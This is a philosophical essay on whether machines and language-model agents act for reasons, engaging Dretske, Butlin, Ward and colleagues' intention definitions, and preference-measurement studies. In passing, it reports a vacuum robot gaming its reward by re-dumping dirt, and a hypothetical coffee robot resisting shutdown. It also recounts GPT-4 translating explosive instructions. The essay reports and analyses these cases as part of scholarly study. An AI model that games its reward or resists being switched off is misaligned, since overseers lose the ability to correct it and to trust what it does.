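Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that we have very good reason to think this argument unsound. If so, weapons' inability to act for the right reasons doesn't give Purves and colleagues the objection in principle they wanted, though other objections might remain. Garry Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), doesn't dispute the claim about machines but uses it to defend the weapons. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it. A weapon that can't act for reasons can't act for bad ones, and Young argues that this makes it morally preferable to ordinary troops, although ideal soldiers would be better in this respect.

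Neither answer requires anyone to say that machines act for reasons. Purves and colleagues assume that machines don't, so their argument isn't evidence for that claim. They had in mind machines that were sophisticated in a narrow domain but couldn't play chess or hold a conversation. In 2015 it was reasonable to assume that such machines had no beliefs and took nothing to be a reason. A weapon controlled by a language agent could at least state that the people in the courtyard are civilians and that this counts against firing, and more argument would be needed to show that the weapon had no attitude behind the statement.

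Even a machine without such attitudes might have to behave in some of the ways that go with them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a useful military robot must tell combatants from everyone else, will sometimes make mistakes, and will then need to respond appropriately to blame. As we saw, commitment to a norm involves accepting criticism. But an engineer could give the robot the right responses to blame without giving it any concern for the people in the courtyard, just as sociopaths sometimes learn to apologise without caring.

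Some philosophers make a similar distinction about animals. Rowlands, in *Sorell vs Rowlands*, holds that some animals act for moral reasons. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, replies that these animals only respond to moral reasons, because acting for a moral reason is normative and requires the ability to track that reason. A denier can say the same of the weapon that holds its fire. But the distinction doesn't separate humans from everything else, and Ring doesn't use it that way, since she thinks Rowlands is wrong to deny that animals are responsible for what they do.

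Another reply to Purves and colleagues, which suits deniers in particular, is that the right reasons need only belong to somebody, such as a commander who sends the weapon because it will spare more civilians than his soldiers would. However, the commander knows nothing about this courtyard, just as the manager knew nothing about the allergy when the order changed. His general wish to spare civilians explains why he sent the weapon, but the reason against firing here is that these people are civilians, which he doesn't know.

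## Are a machine's goals its own, and is anything good for it?

The weapon has nothing to gain or lose from what happens in the courtyard. The lunch software has no stake in the meal either. It won't eat the risotto, has no friends among the guests, and won't worry if one of them ends up in hospital. Some deniers think this is why machines never act for reasons. They hold that acting for a reason means acting for the sake of something good, and that machines lack the relation to good things that this requires.

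Collings bases the denial on this thought. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Goods make up reasons for action. The guest's health is a good, for example, and it gives people a reason to cancel the noodles.
2. An agent acts for a reason only if it stands in the right relation to the good in question.
3. Machines don't stand in that relation to any good.
4. So machines don't act for reasons.

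Cancelling the noodles protects the guest's health no matter who or what does it. So a denier who uses this argument has to say what the right relation is, and why the manager has it and the software doesn't.

### Seeing some good in the act

One answer comes from medieval philosophers, who held that whatever we pursue, we pursue under the guise of the good, meaning that we see something good in it. Anscombe defended a version of this idea in her 1957 book *Intention*. She imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, not for any purpose, but just because he wants it. Anscombe thought we couldn't make sense of this until he told us what was desirable about the mud. If he said it smelled of the river he grew up beside, we would understand him. He has to see something good in the mud, even if he is wrong that it's worth having.

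On this account, the manager sees some good in the guest's staying well, and the software sees no good in anything. But this is the recognition requirement again, applied to the purpose of the act instead of the consideration behind it. Dogs raise the same problem for it, and so do angry people. Someone who slams a door because her husband has insulted her may see nothing good in slamming it, even at the time. Many philosophers still think that we can't reason about what to do without treating our conclusion as justified. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, explores two strategies for resisting that view. If either works, an agent could reason its way to an action without seeing the action as justified, and a denier couldn't assume that Anscombe is right.

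A simpler answer is that the good an agent acts for must be good *for the agent*. On this view, nothing is good for the software, so it never has anything to act for. But the manager cancels the noodles for the sake of the guest's health, even if she gains nothing from it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends also acts for a reason, though it does him no good.

In the most plausible form of the argument, deniers say that the good must *matter* to the agent. The manager won't benefit, but the guest's health matters to her, whereas nothing matters to the software. Researchers have measured what look like preferences in language models, but a denier can accept the measurements and still doubt that anything matters to the models. Deniers do need to explain what it is for something to matter to an agent, though. If they say only that the software isn't conscious, the talk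 of goods adds nothing to the argument from consciousness. They have tried two other explanations, that a machine's goals really belong to other people and that a machine has no life to lose.

### Borrowed goals and borrowed meanings

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes a program that monitors its users' mental health. When the signs are unclear, the program overestimates the risk that a user will harm herself, and advises her to get help. Popa argues that we can't explain this behavior by the program's workings alone, and that it makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

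Popa accepts that some systems can set goals for themselves, but says these are sub-goals that serve a higher goal people chose. The lunch software fits this description. Nobody told it to get rid of the noodles, but doing so served the goal of ordering lunch, which the manager had given it. Popa thinks the same would be true of artificial organisms that had offspring. Dogs have puppies because they, like other animals, have reproduction as a goal, whereas the artificial organisms would reproduce because a research team had found this cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

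Popa allows machines a minimal kind of agency and denies only that they are moral agents, in order to keep people responsible for what machines do. To get from Popa's claim about goals to the conclusion that machines don't act for reasons, we have to add that nothing can act for a reason in pursuit of a borrowed goal.

Every day, people act on goals that others have given them. The caterer's driver takes the risotto to the fourth floor because the meeting is there. His boss gave him the goal of delivering it, but the location of the meeting is still his reason for pressing the button in the lift. A denier can answer that the driver took on his boss's goal for the sake of something he wanted anyway, such as his wages. On this view, borrowed goals can give an agent reasons as long as they connect with a goal that isn't borrowed, and the software has no such goal.

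Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a similar claim about meaning. A woman who looks into a yard may think there is a dog in it. Her thought is about a dog whether or not anybody interprets it, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because we interpret it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the meaning of the woman's thought intrinsic and the meaning of the reading derived, and says that language models, like thermometers, have only derived meaning. If that is right, "One guest is allergic to peanuts" is about an allergy for us but not for the software, so the software can't act in the light of it.

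Keshet relies partly on Searle's Chinese Room and partly on how language models produce text. In Keshet's description, a model trains on other people's text and only afterwards produces words of its own, which it picks by a weighted lottery. Keshet argues that a lottery isn't a choice. That is true, and the partial randomness of a model's output is no evidence that the model acts for reasons. But the description leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own output during training. The best objection to the claim about derived meaning depends on this kind of learning.

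### The red tile

According to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Fred Dretske's account of reasons starts from Davidson's idea that reasons make sense of behaviour by causing it. On this view, reasons are beliefs, desires and other states that have content. Dretske worried about how the *content* could do any of the causing. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the glass would have shattered whatever her words meant. Perhaps the sentence about the allergy also affects the lunch only through its shape, and not through its meaning.

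His solution was that an inner state is a reason when it came to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks this into three conditions:

1. The system has an inner state that goes with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

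Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets, but we can use a small robot instead. The robot starts each run at a junction, on a tile that is either red or blue. Whenever the tile is red, the robot's camera puts it into a state we can call its red state. If the tile is red, turning left takes the robot to a room with a charger, and driving onto the charger earns ten points. Turning right earns one point immediately and ends the run. If the tile is blue, the charger is on the right, and turning left leads to a dead end.

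At first the robot turns at random. It learns by a method called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of how many points will follow if the robot does *a* in situation *s*. After every step it works out how far wrong the estimate was:

> error = *r* + γ × Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the number of points the robot has just earned, *s′* is the situation it is now in, and *a′* is the best thing to do there according to its current estimates. The discount γ makes later points count for a little less than immediate ones. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let the robot correct each estimate by half the error. Suppose that on its first three runs with a red tile it happens to turn left:

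1. On the first run, the left turn earns nothing, and the robot has no estimate yet for the charger room. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. Then it drives on to the charger and earns ten points, and its estimate for driving on rises from 0 to 5.
2. On the second run, the left turn still earns nothing, but it leads to a room that now looks promising. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for turning left on red rises to 2.25. The estimate for driving on rises to 7.5.
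3. On the third run, the error for the left turn is 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, and the estimate rises to 4.5.

After many more runs, the estimate for turning left on red gets close to 9, while the estimate for turning right never gets above 1. The robot therefore ends up turning left whenever it is in its red state.

The red state now controls the left turn because red tiles went with a charger on the left. If somebody had laid the coloured tiles at random, the red state would have been just as easy to detect but would never have gained this control. So what the state indicated helped give it control of the wheels. Nobody had to interpret the state for this to happen, since the engineers could have watched only the score and never found out that the robot was using tile colour.

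In a thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The bend both indicates the temperature and turns on the heating, but the strip is in the circuit because an engineer knew what the bend indicated and wired it up accordingly. If the indication was anyone's reason for acting, it was the engineer's. If she had wired the thermostat backwards, it would have gone on heating warm rooms, whereas a robot that kept learning would have corrected itself.

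This is a good answer to Keshet. The robot's red state plays its role whether or not anyone reads it, unlike the number on the thermometer. The robot also seems able to make mistakes. If an orange tile looks red under a street lamp and the robot turns left into a wall, it has gone wrong by a standard that comes from its own past. It isn't clear exactly what that standard is. The state might mean "red tile", or "charger on the left", or "tile that looks red in this light", in which case the robot made no mistake about the tile. But the same question arises for a frog that snaps at a lead pellet, and for many human thoughts.

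A denier can still say that Dretske has explained how the robot came to be wired as it is, but not what it acts on. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues that Dretske's concept of cause has two meanings, which Dutch separates as *oorzaak* (roughly "cause") and *reden* (roughly "reason"). If he switches between them, the link between red tiles and chargers may be only an explanatory reason for the turn. The objection has some force against a robot this simple, which has a number attached to turning left but does not represent the charger while it is at the junction.

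Dretske himself denied that machines act for reasons. In a 1985 paper he claimed that people respond to what symbols mean, while machines respond only to the symbols. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, replies that even in people a symbol can't cause anything by virtue of its meaning. By 1993, according to Butlin, Dretske was arguing that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing gets its abilities from its makers. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about artificial networks that learn. The robot, for example, learned to turn left on red rather than getting that ability from its engineers.

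### Learning what leads where

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Training gave it an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and the pattern came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything, and hardly anyone would call it an agent.

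AlexNet was trained by supervised learning. After each picture, the training procedure gave it the correct answer, and its own answer had no effect on which picture came next. The robot got points instead of correct answers, sometimes only after several steps, and each turn it took changed what it saw next. To do well, it had to learn which actions led to places where it could get points.

Butlin builds this difference into a definition. An agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. The process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it must be influenced by information about which outputs lead to which inputs, and must work to increase some particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. The robot meets the definition because it learned to give up one point now for ten points later. A program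 that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't meet it, because pulling one lever never changes which levers are available next.

Butlin also argues that such a history gives a system goals. Many philosophers of biology think the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood led hearts to persist. Training can give functions to parts of a network in the same way, as it did in AlexNet. But a goal belongs to a whole system and explains what that system does over a series of steps. The robot turns left because turning left has tended to get it to the charger, so reaching the charger is a standard by which its turns can succeed or fail.

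Suppose engineers recorded the robot's turns and used supervised learning to train a second robot to copy them. The second robot would behave exactly like the first, but on Butlin's view it would have no goals and wouldn't be an agent, because only the first robot learned from where its turns led. He says much the same about language models that have learned only to predict text. When such a model writes, each word becomes part of its next input. But during training its guesses didn't affect its later inputs, so it couldn't learn to choose one word for the sake of what it could do next.

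This supports the suspicion that language models only imitate people who have goals, but it applies to only one stage of their training. Developers could also let the lunch software practise on thousands of invented lunches and score it at the end of each by whether all the guests could eat. Its early steps would then affect its later inputs, and training would strengthen or weaken those steps according to the final score. On Butlin's account, that would give the software goals, even though it learned English by prediction.

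It may seem odd that two machines with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have goals. Philosophers raise a similar objection with Swampman, a perfect copy of a living person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that many people feel sure Swampman's states would have content, which is a problem for Dretske and anyone else who makes content depend on history. Butlin accepts that Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first. But someone objecting to the denier doesn't have to settle this dispute, since he only needs the right kind of learning to be *enough* for goals. If Swampman has goals without any history, there are more ways to get them than Butlin thought, which doesn't help the denier.

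The more serious limit is that Butlin's account is about minimal agency. It counts a program that has learned to play an Atari game by its score as an agent, and Butlin says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. An objector who wants to show that machines act for reasons would do better to choose a different robot, one that uses a method Butlin describes called R-Max. This method keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how many points each place is worth. It works out where each possible series of actions would lead, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and takes the first step of the best one. The robot turns left because its tables put the charger on the left. If someone moves the charger and the table changes, the robot can change direction on its next run without slowly unlearning the old turn. The charger's position helps determine which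 action the robot selects, much as it would in a person's practical reasoning.

The obvious reply is that the robot found its own route to the charger, but an engineer chose its goal by deciding that reaching it was worth ten points.

### Where people's goals come from

Nobody chooses their first goals. The bird likes the pellets because ancestors that liked such food left more offspring. The manager cares about her guests because human beings evolved in groups and because her parents taught her to share. If a goal is borrowed whenever something outside the agent put it there, then the manager's goals are borrowed too, and the argument that machines don't act for reasons implies that nobody does.

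Deniers can answer that humans have nobody to borrow their goals from, because evolution doesn't want anything. Popa similarly contrasts living things, whose goals we can explain by nature and nurture, with AI systems, whose designers set their goals. But it is hard to see why a designer's plan for the robot should matter to the robot's reasons. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor can still prescribe penicillin because her patient has an infection.

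Alfred Mele gives a more extreme example in the debate about free will. He imagines a goddess who wants a certain thing done in thirty years' time. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, having worked out that it will grow into a man who will then think carefully about whether to do that thing, judge it best and do it. Philosophers disagree about whether this man acts freely and whether he would deserve any blame. But he deliberates and acts on his conclusion, so he acts for reasons if anyone does. His origins threaten at most his freedom or his responsibility. For the same reason, even if Popa is right that we shouldn't hold machines responsible, that doesn't support the denial that they act for reasons.

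The word "borrowed" also suggests that the machine is pursuing the designer's goal, which isn't always true. In their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that a robot vacuum cleaner that gets points for picking up dirt can do very well by tipping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor, so we can't explain the tipping by saying that the machine is extending her agency. Popa might call it a sub-goal of picking up dirt, which the designer did specify. But she never wanted dirt picked up for its own sake, and the machine's behaviour now makes sense only in terms of a goal that nobody else has. People's goals have drifted from their source in the same way. Evolution favoured sex because it led to children, but people use contraception to have sex without having children.

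So the point about borrowed goals fails unless something is added to it. The taste of the pellets is basic for the bird, just as the charger's ten points are basic for the robot. If the bird's goal can matter to it and the robot's can't, where the goals came from doesn't explain the difference.

### Having a life to lose

Perhaps it lies in what happens to them if they fail. A bird that finds no food dies, while a robot that never reaches the charger only gets a low score. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, develop this idea into an account of agency. Their model agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar:

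1. The bacterium constantly makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
2. Because it has to keep doing this or fall apart, some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar feeds it, and poisons break down its membrane.
3. It changes its own behaviour accordingly, by swimming to where there is more sugar.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models don't meet these conditions. A model neither makes nor maintains itself, and its output doesn't affect whether it continues to exist. Its standards come from a training score that people designed. They think that adding memory, tools and planning makes a model less passive, so it partly meets the third condition, but that it still isn't a genuine agent without the other two. Their account comes from a tradition that starts with living bodies, and they acknowledge that philosophers who think of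 the mind as a processor of information will find it hard to say why language models aren't agents.

The account neatly explains how something can be good for a thing without anyone deciding that it is. But it seems too broad as an account of acting for reasons. The bacterium has more at stake than the lunch software ever will, and hardly anyone thinks it swims for the reason that there is sugar ahead. So having a life to lose is at most part of what acting for a reason requires. Barandiaran and Almendros don't say that the bacterium acts for a reason, since their subject is agency in a broad sense.

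Many of our reasons also seem to have little to do with staying alive. A hunger striker refuses food because his government has jailed his friends, even though he knows he may die. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that living things maintain more than their bodies. Our habits, they say, also form a network that keeps itself going, and a person's actions express and preserve who she is. Barandiaran struggles to write his sentences correctly because he sees himself as a philosopher, not to feed his cells. The hunger striker may likewise be preserving himself as the kind of man who doesn't abandon his friends.

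That answer makes it harder to exclude machines. Suppose the lunch software keeps notes on how it deals with orders, consults them every time and adds to them when something goes wrong, so that its way of working sustains and develops itself. Barandiaran and Almendros would object that the software runs no risk, since nothing happens to the notes if a guest falls ill. But the company could easily change that by deleting the notes of any assistant whose guests fell ill twice in a month. The software's way of working would then survive only if it kept the guests safe. It would be strange if this policy made the allergy the software's reason for ordering risotto, when the emails, the orders and everything connecting them stayed the same.

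They also argue that language models have no concern for whether they succeed, because they can often identify an error in their own work when someone asks but never notice it unprompted. Where this is true, it does count against saying that a model is trying to get something right. But it is a fact about how particular systems behave. If the lunch software reads the caterer's confirmation, sees noodles on it and sends a correction before anyone complains, it has noticed its mistake unprompted.

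The argument's remaining claim is that nothing can matter to a thing unless some things are good or bad for it. The manager has a life that can go well or badly, and perhaps the guest's health can matter to her only because things already matter to her on her own account. But if "matter" means that she would *feel* it, the argument does rest on consciousness after all. If it means only that she takes the guest's health into account, gives up other things for it and corrects herself when she has put it at risk, a machine could do the same without being alive.

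### Reasons for smoke detectors

Collings's argument seems to leave machines with no reasons at all. Many philosophers would agree, but because they think there can't be a normative reason for something to do one thing rather than another unless it is an agent. Watkins (2025) disagrees in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, arguing that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when there is smoke around it, and for a Venus flytrap to close when an insect sets it off. Watkins thinks this is a problem for any theory on which a normative reason is whatever would count as a reason in good practical reasoning, since a flytrap doesn't reason.

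If Watkins is right, deniers can't argue that because the software isn't an agent, there are no reasons for it to do anything, and so none for it to act on. They could say that the reasons are really ours, because we want to wake up if the house is on fire. That is plausible for the smoke detector but not for the flytrap, since we don't need it to eat.

Smoke is a reason for a smoke detector to sound, and it also causes the detector to sound, but the detector doesn't sound *for the reason that* there is smoke. The same fact can therefore be both a normative reason and a cause without being a motivating reason. So an objector gains nothing by showing that there was a reason for the lunch software to drop the noodles and that the allergy made it do so.

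He might try to close the gap with a principle from Bernard Williams, who claimed that if someone has a normative reason to do something, it must be possible for her to do it for that reason (Sinclair 2016, *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting for those Reasons*). Applied to the smoke detector, this would mean that detectors can act for reasons. Few people will believe that. Most will say instead that Watkins is wrong about detectors or that Williams's principle holds only for agents. Either way, the principle doesn't show that any machine acts for a reason.

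The smoke detector does not act for a reason, because what makes smoke a reason to sound the alarm has no effect on whether it sounds. Smoke is a reason because people may need to get out, but the detector also sounds over burnt toast, and it would sound in an empty house about to be demolished. The manager would not cancel the noodles if the guest had already dropped out of the lunch, because cancelling them would no longer protect anybody. We can test whether the software would cancel them anyway.

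## Tests that change what an action would achieve

Suppose the guest is still coming, but the caterer writes that the noodles no longer contain peanuts. The guest is still allergic and her email is still in the inbox, but cancelling the noodles would no longer make her any safer. Software that was trying to protect her should therefore leave them on the order, whereas software that drops a dish whenever an email mentions an allergy to it will drop them anyway.

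Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this kind of test into a definition, probably the most exact we have for inferring a machine's reasons from its behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. This is the intention *with which* someone acts, as when the manager changes the order with the intention of protecting a guest, and they connect it with the agent's reasons for its choice. If a machine meets the definition, an objector can say that it acts for the sake of something, and it is hard to see how it could do that without acting for a reason.

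### Safety, price and packaging

Suppose the software assigns 10 points to the guest's safety. It subtracts 3 points for the caterer's peanut-free menu and 1 for the standard menu, which includes peanuts. The peanut-free dishes also come individually wrapped, but packaging doesn't affect the score.

| | Peanut-free menu | Standard menu |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Safety guaranteed on the standard menu | 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
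| Extra packaging guaranteed on the standard menu | 7 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The software orders the peanut-free menu. If the guest were safe on the standard menu too, that menu would score 9, and the software would order it rather than pay extra. So the software intended to keep her safe. If the packaging were guaranteed whichever menu it ordered, the standard menu would still score −1 and the software would still order the peanut-free one. The packaging was therefore a side effect, even if the software predicted it.

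An agent can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to get beans before it can fetch coffee. It intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if they were certain to be there anyway. If it resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready, it intends that too for the same reason, which is partly why people who work on AI safety want a definition like this.

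### The formal version

The full definition uses structural causal influence models. A model of this kind is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with rules for how each effect depends on its causes. It contains decisions, which the agent makes, utilities, which are the numbers the agent tries to make as large as possible, and chance variables, which cover everything else. For the lunch, the diagram might contain these arrows:

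- allergy → email → menu
- allergy and menu → safety → utility
- menu → cost → utility
- menu → packaging

The menu is the decision, and the arrow from the email to the menu shows what information the software has when it chooses. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. No path leads from the packaging to utility, so we could have ruled it out without calculating anything. But an outcome can lie on such a path without being intended. The extra cost of the peanut-free menu affects the software's utility, but the software didn't order that menu in order to spend more.

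The simple definition goes wrong when an agent has several reasons. Suppose the peanut-free menu is also the only one a vegetarian guest can eat, and feeding her is worth another 6 points. The peanut-free menu now scores 10 + 6 − 3 = 13. Guaranteeing safety raises the standard menu's score to only 9, and guaranteeing the vegetarian's lunch raises it to only 5. Neither is enough, so the simple definition implies that the software intended neither, which can't be right. Guaranteeing both raises the score to 15. The refined definition therefore applies to *sets* of outcomes. Every outcome in a set counts as intended if guaranteeing the whole set would make the other action at least as good, and guaranteeing only part of it would not. The second condition excludes the packaging.

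The test also needs refining to handle chance. Suppose there is an even chance that the allergic guest will stay at home, where the food can't harm her. The peanut-free menu scores 7 either way. The standard menu scores 9 if she stays at home and −1 if she comes, so on average it scores 4. Guaranteeing her safety if she comes would raise that average to 9. Guaranteeing it if she stays at home would change nothing. So the software intentionally keeps her safe only when she comes, although it places the same order in both cases. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacked this refinement and implied that agents could intend outcomes they knew they couldn't influence.

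All of this goes into one inequality. An agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if, for some other policy π′ that it could have followed,

> E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in W at the values it has under π]

and no smaller choice of Y or W would make this true. A policy is a rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does, U is its total utility, and E stands for the average over the ways chance might turn out. In the first lunch example, π orders the peanut-free menu, π′ orders the standard one, Y is the guest's safety, and the inequality is 7 ≤ 9.

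The model is supposed to represent the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues discuss the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say Louis didn't intend this because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. His ignorance is only part of the explanation, because if he had recognised his uncle and lost control at the sight of him, he still would not have killed him intentionally. A defender of the definition can reply that losing control isn't a decision. But then we need to know which of an agent's movements are decisions before we can draw the diagram, and that was the hard part of Davidson's mountaineer case.

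### Testing real systems

We have no direct way to get the lunch software's diagram, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition that leaves out utilities and beliefs. We fix an outcome and see whether the system's policy changes. If it does, we count the outcome as intended (again with the proviso about smaller sets).

They first apply this to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, one agent always started at the left end of the level and found the coin at the right end. When the experimenters later put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin made no difference to what it did, so the coin wasn't its reason for going there, or at least wasn't a sufficient one. A second agent, trained on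 levels with coins in many different places, would have looked much the same as the first on ordinary levels. But when a coin was put directly in front of it, it no longer headed for the far end, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues tested only one language model, GPT-4, from 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When his message included the fact that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was meant to get him medical help.

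They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed it was a good choice, but if he had suggested an apple, it went on hinting. In another version, the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered him first towards "monkey" and, once he had said it, towards "banana". These are demonstrations with one or two exchanges each, and we can't tell from them how often GPT-4 would have behaved like this.

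The last demonstration went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text with instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

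To tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed, we have to give it more text, and that text may affect it in other ways. So we should also test it with a similar sentence that doesn't say the outcome is guaranteed. If GPT-4 also refuses when the user says he has *no* idea how to make C-4, the change had nothing to do with what he already knew. The apple served this purpose in the banana game. In the lunch example, we would compare an email saying that the noodles no longer contain peanuts with one saying that they still do. If the software keeps the noodles only after the first email, the word "peanuts" can't explain the difference.

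### Thermostats, again

A denier can reply that the test is too easy. A thermostat leaves the heating off when the sun is already keeping the room at twenty degrees, so it also behaves differently when the outcome is guaranteed. One might object that only its input has changed, not its policy of switching on when the room is cold, but GPT-4's weights didn't change between prompts either. Ward and colleagues counted an answer with a different meaning as a change of policy, and a thermostat can meet a standard that loose. They acknowledge that the behavioural definition may apply to "a very broad range of systems".

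An objector can ask for more kinds of guarantee. The thermostat responds only to how warm the room is. It will heat the house for a month while the family is away, so it isn't heating the house for the sake of anyone's comfort. The lunch software might keep the noodles if the recipe changed, if the guest said she was bringing sandwiches, or if the meeting moved online. The only thing these cases have in common is that the noodles could no longer hurt her.

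That rules out the thermostat but not every simple optimiser. The robot that uses its tables to plan a route to the charger, for example, fully meets the definition within its tiny world. If we gave it the charger's ten points whichever way it turned, and updated its tables, it would no longer favour the left turn. Some objectors will accept that it turns left for a reason. The others have to add a condition, such as a wide enough range of beliefs and goals, so that meeting the original definition is no longer sufficient for acting for a reason.

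Perhaps we should measure how far a system behaves like something with intentions, instead of sorting systems into those that have them and those that don't. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test along these lines. Evaluators give a system between 0 and 4 points for each of five things:

- purpose, or behaviour directed at a stable objective
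- foresight about consequences
- volition, which means starting things without a prompt
- commitment over time, including after interruptions
- coherence between its means, its ends and its explanations

The average of the five scores places the system on one of five levels, from 0 for an average below 1 to 4 for an average of 3.6 or more. Chiappetta and Mahari want systems at higher levels to face stricter human oversight. Their only example so far is a hypothetical contract-drafting system, which they score at about 3.0. They call the test a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and warn that systems might fake intention while being evaluated.

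Even a validated version of the score would measure the system in general, while the dispute about reasons is about why it did a particular thing. The manager who knocks the satay stick out of her guest's hand acts for a reason, though she shows hardly any planning or persistence. And software with full marks on all five counts might still have ordered the risotto because it was cheap.

### Must the agent be a perfect optimiser?

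The behavioural test is meant to show what the agent itself intended. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of the definition agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it does what is best by its own utilities however we change the situation. (They also assume that it switches policy only when it gains by switching.) They suggest that GPT-4 is close enough to robustly optimal, since it adapts to a wide range of tasks, but admit that it is unclear how far language models are like this. A denier can reply that no real machine is robustly optimal, so we can't infer its intentions from its behaviour.

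The assumption does matter, because it rules out at least some of the wayward causes that give Davidson's account so much trouble. In the earlier example, the software's concern for the guests overloads its memory, so it restarts and places the caterer's default order, which happens to be risotto. If we tell it that the noodles are safe, it doesn't overload or restart, and the noodles stay on the order. It passes the test, although it didn't order the risotto to protect anybody. But if the caterer's default were satay, the software would restart and order satay, which it wouldn't do if it were choosing the best lunch for her. A robustly optimal agent could never depend on luck like this, so we can look for wayward causes by making more changes.

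But people aren't robustly optimal, and for that reason the behavioural test sometimes does better. Consider again the manager who cares about the allergy but switches to risotto purely because it is cheaper. If safety is worth 10 to her, risotto costs 1 and noodles cost 3, then risotto scores 9 and noodles score −3. Guaranteeing safety would raise the noodles to 7, guaranteeing the low price would raise them to −1, and only guaranteeing both would raise them to 9. By the inequality, then, she intended both to save money and to protect the guest, even though we supposed that her concern for the guest played no part. The behavioural test correctly finds that she acted on the price, because she wouldn't have changed the order if the noodles had cost the same as the risotto.

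The inequality fails because it assumes that she acts on everything she cares about. So the denier is right that the two versions can differ, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is the worse guide. He can still ask whether a language model has anything like the stable values that these sums assume.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders, and then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

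> P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average one point higher than *y* and each variance is a half, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

This fitted larger language models better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring parrots to kayaks, kayaks to money and money to parrots. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. They also valued some situations roughly according to what those situations were likely to lead to, which looks like wanting something as a means. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities of what would follow with unrealistic ones.

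It is less clear that the preferences explain anything the models do. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these questions are still about what the model would prefer, only without a list of options.

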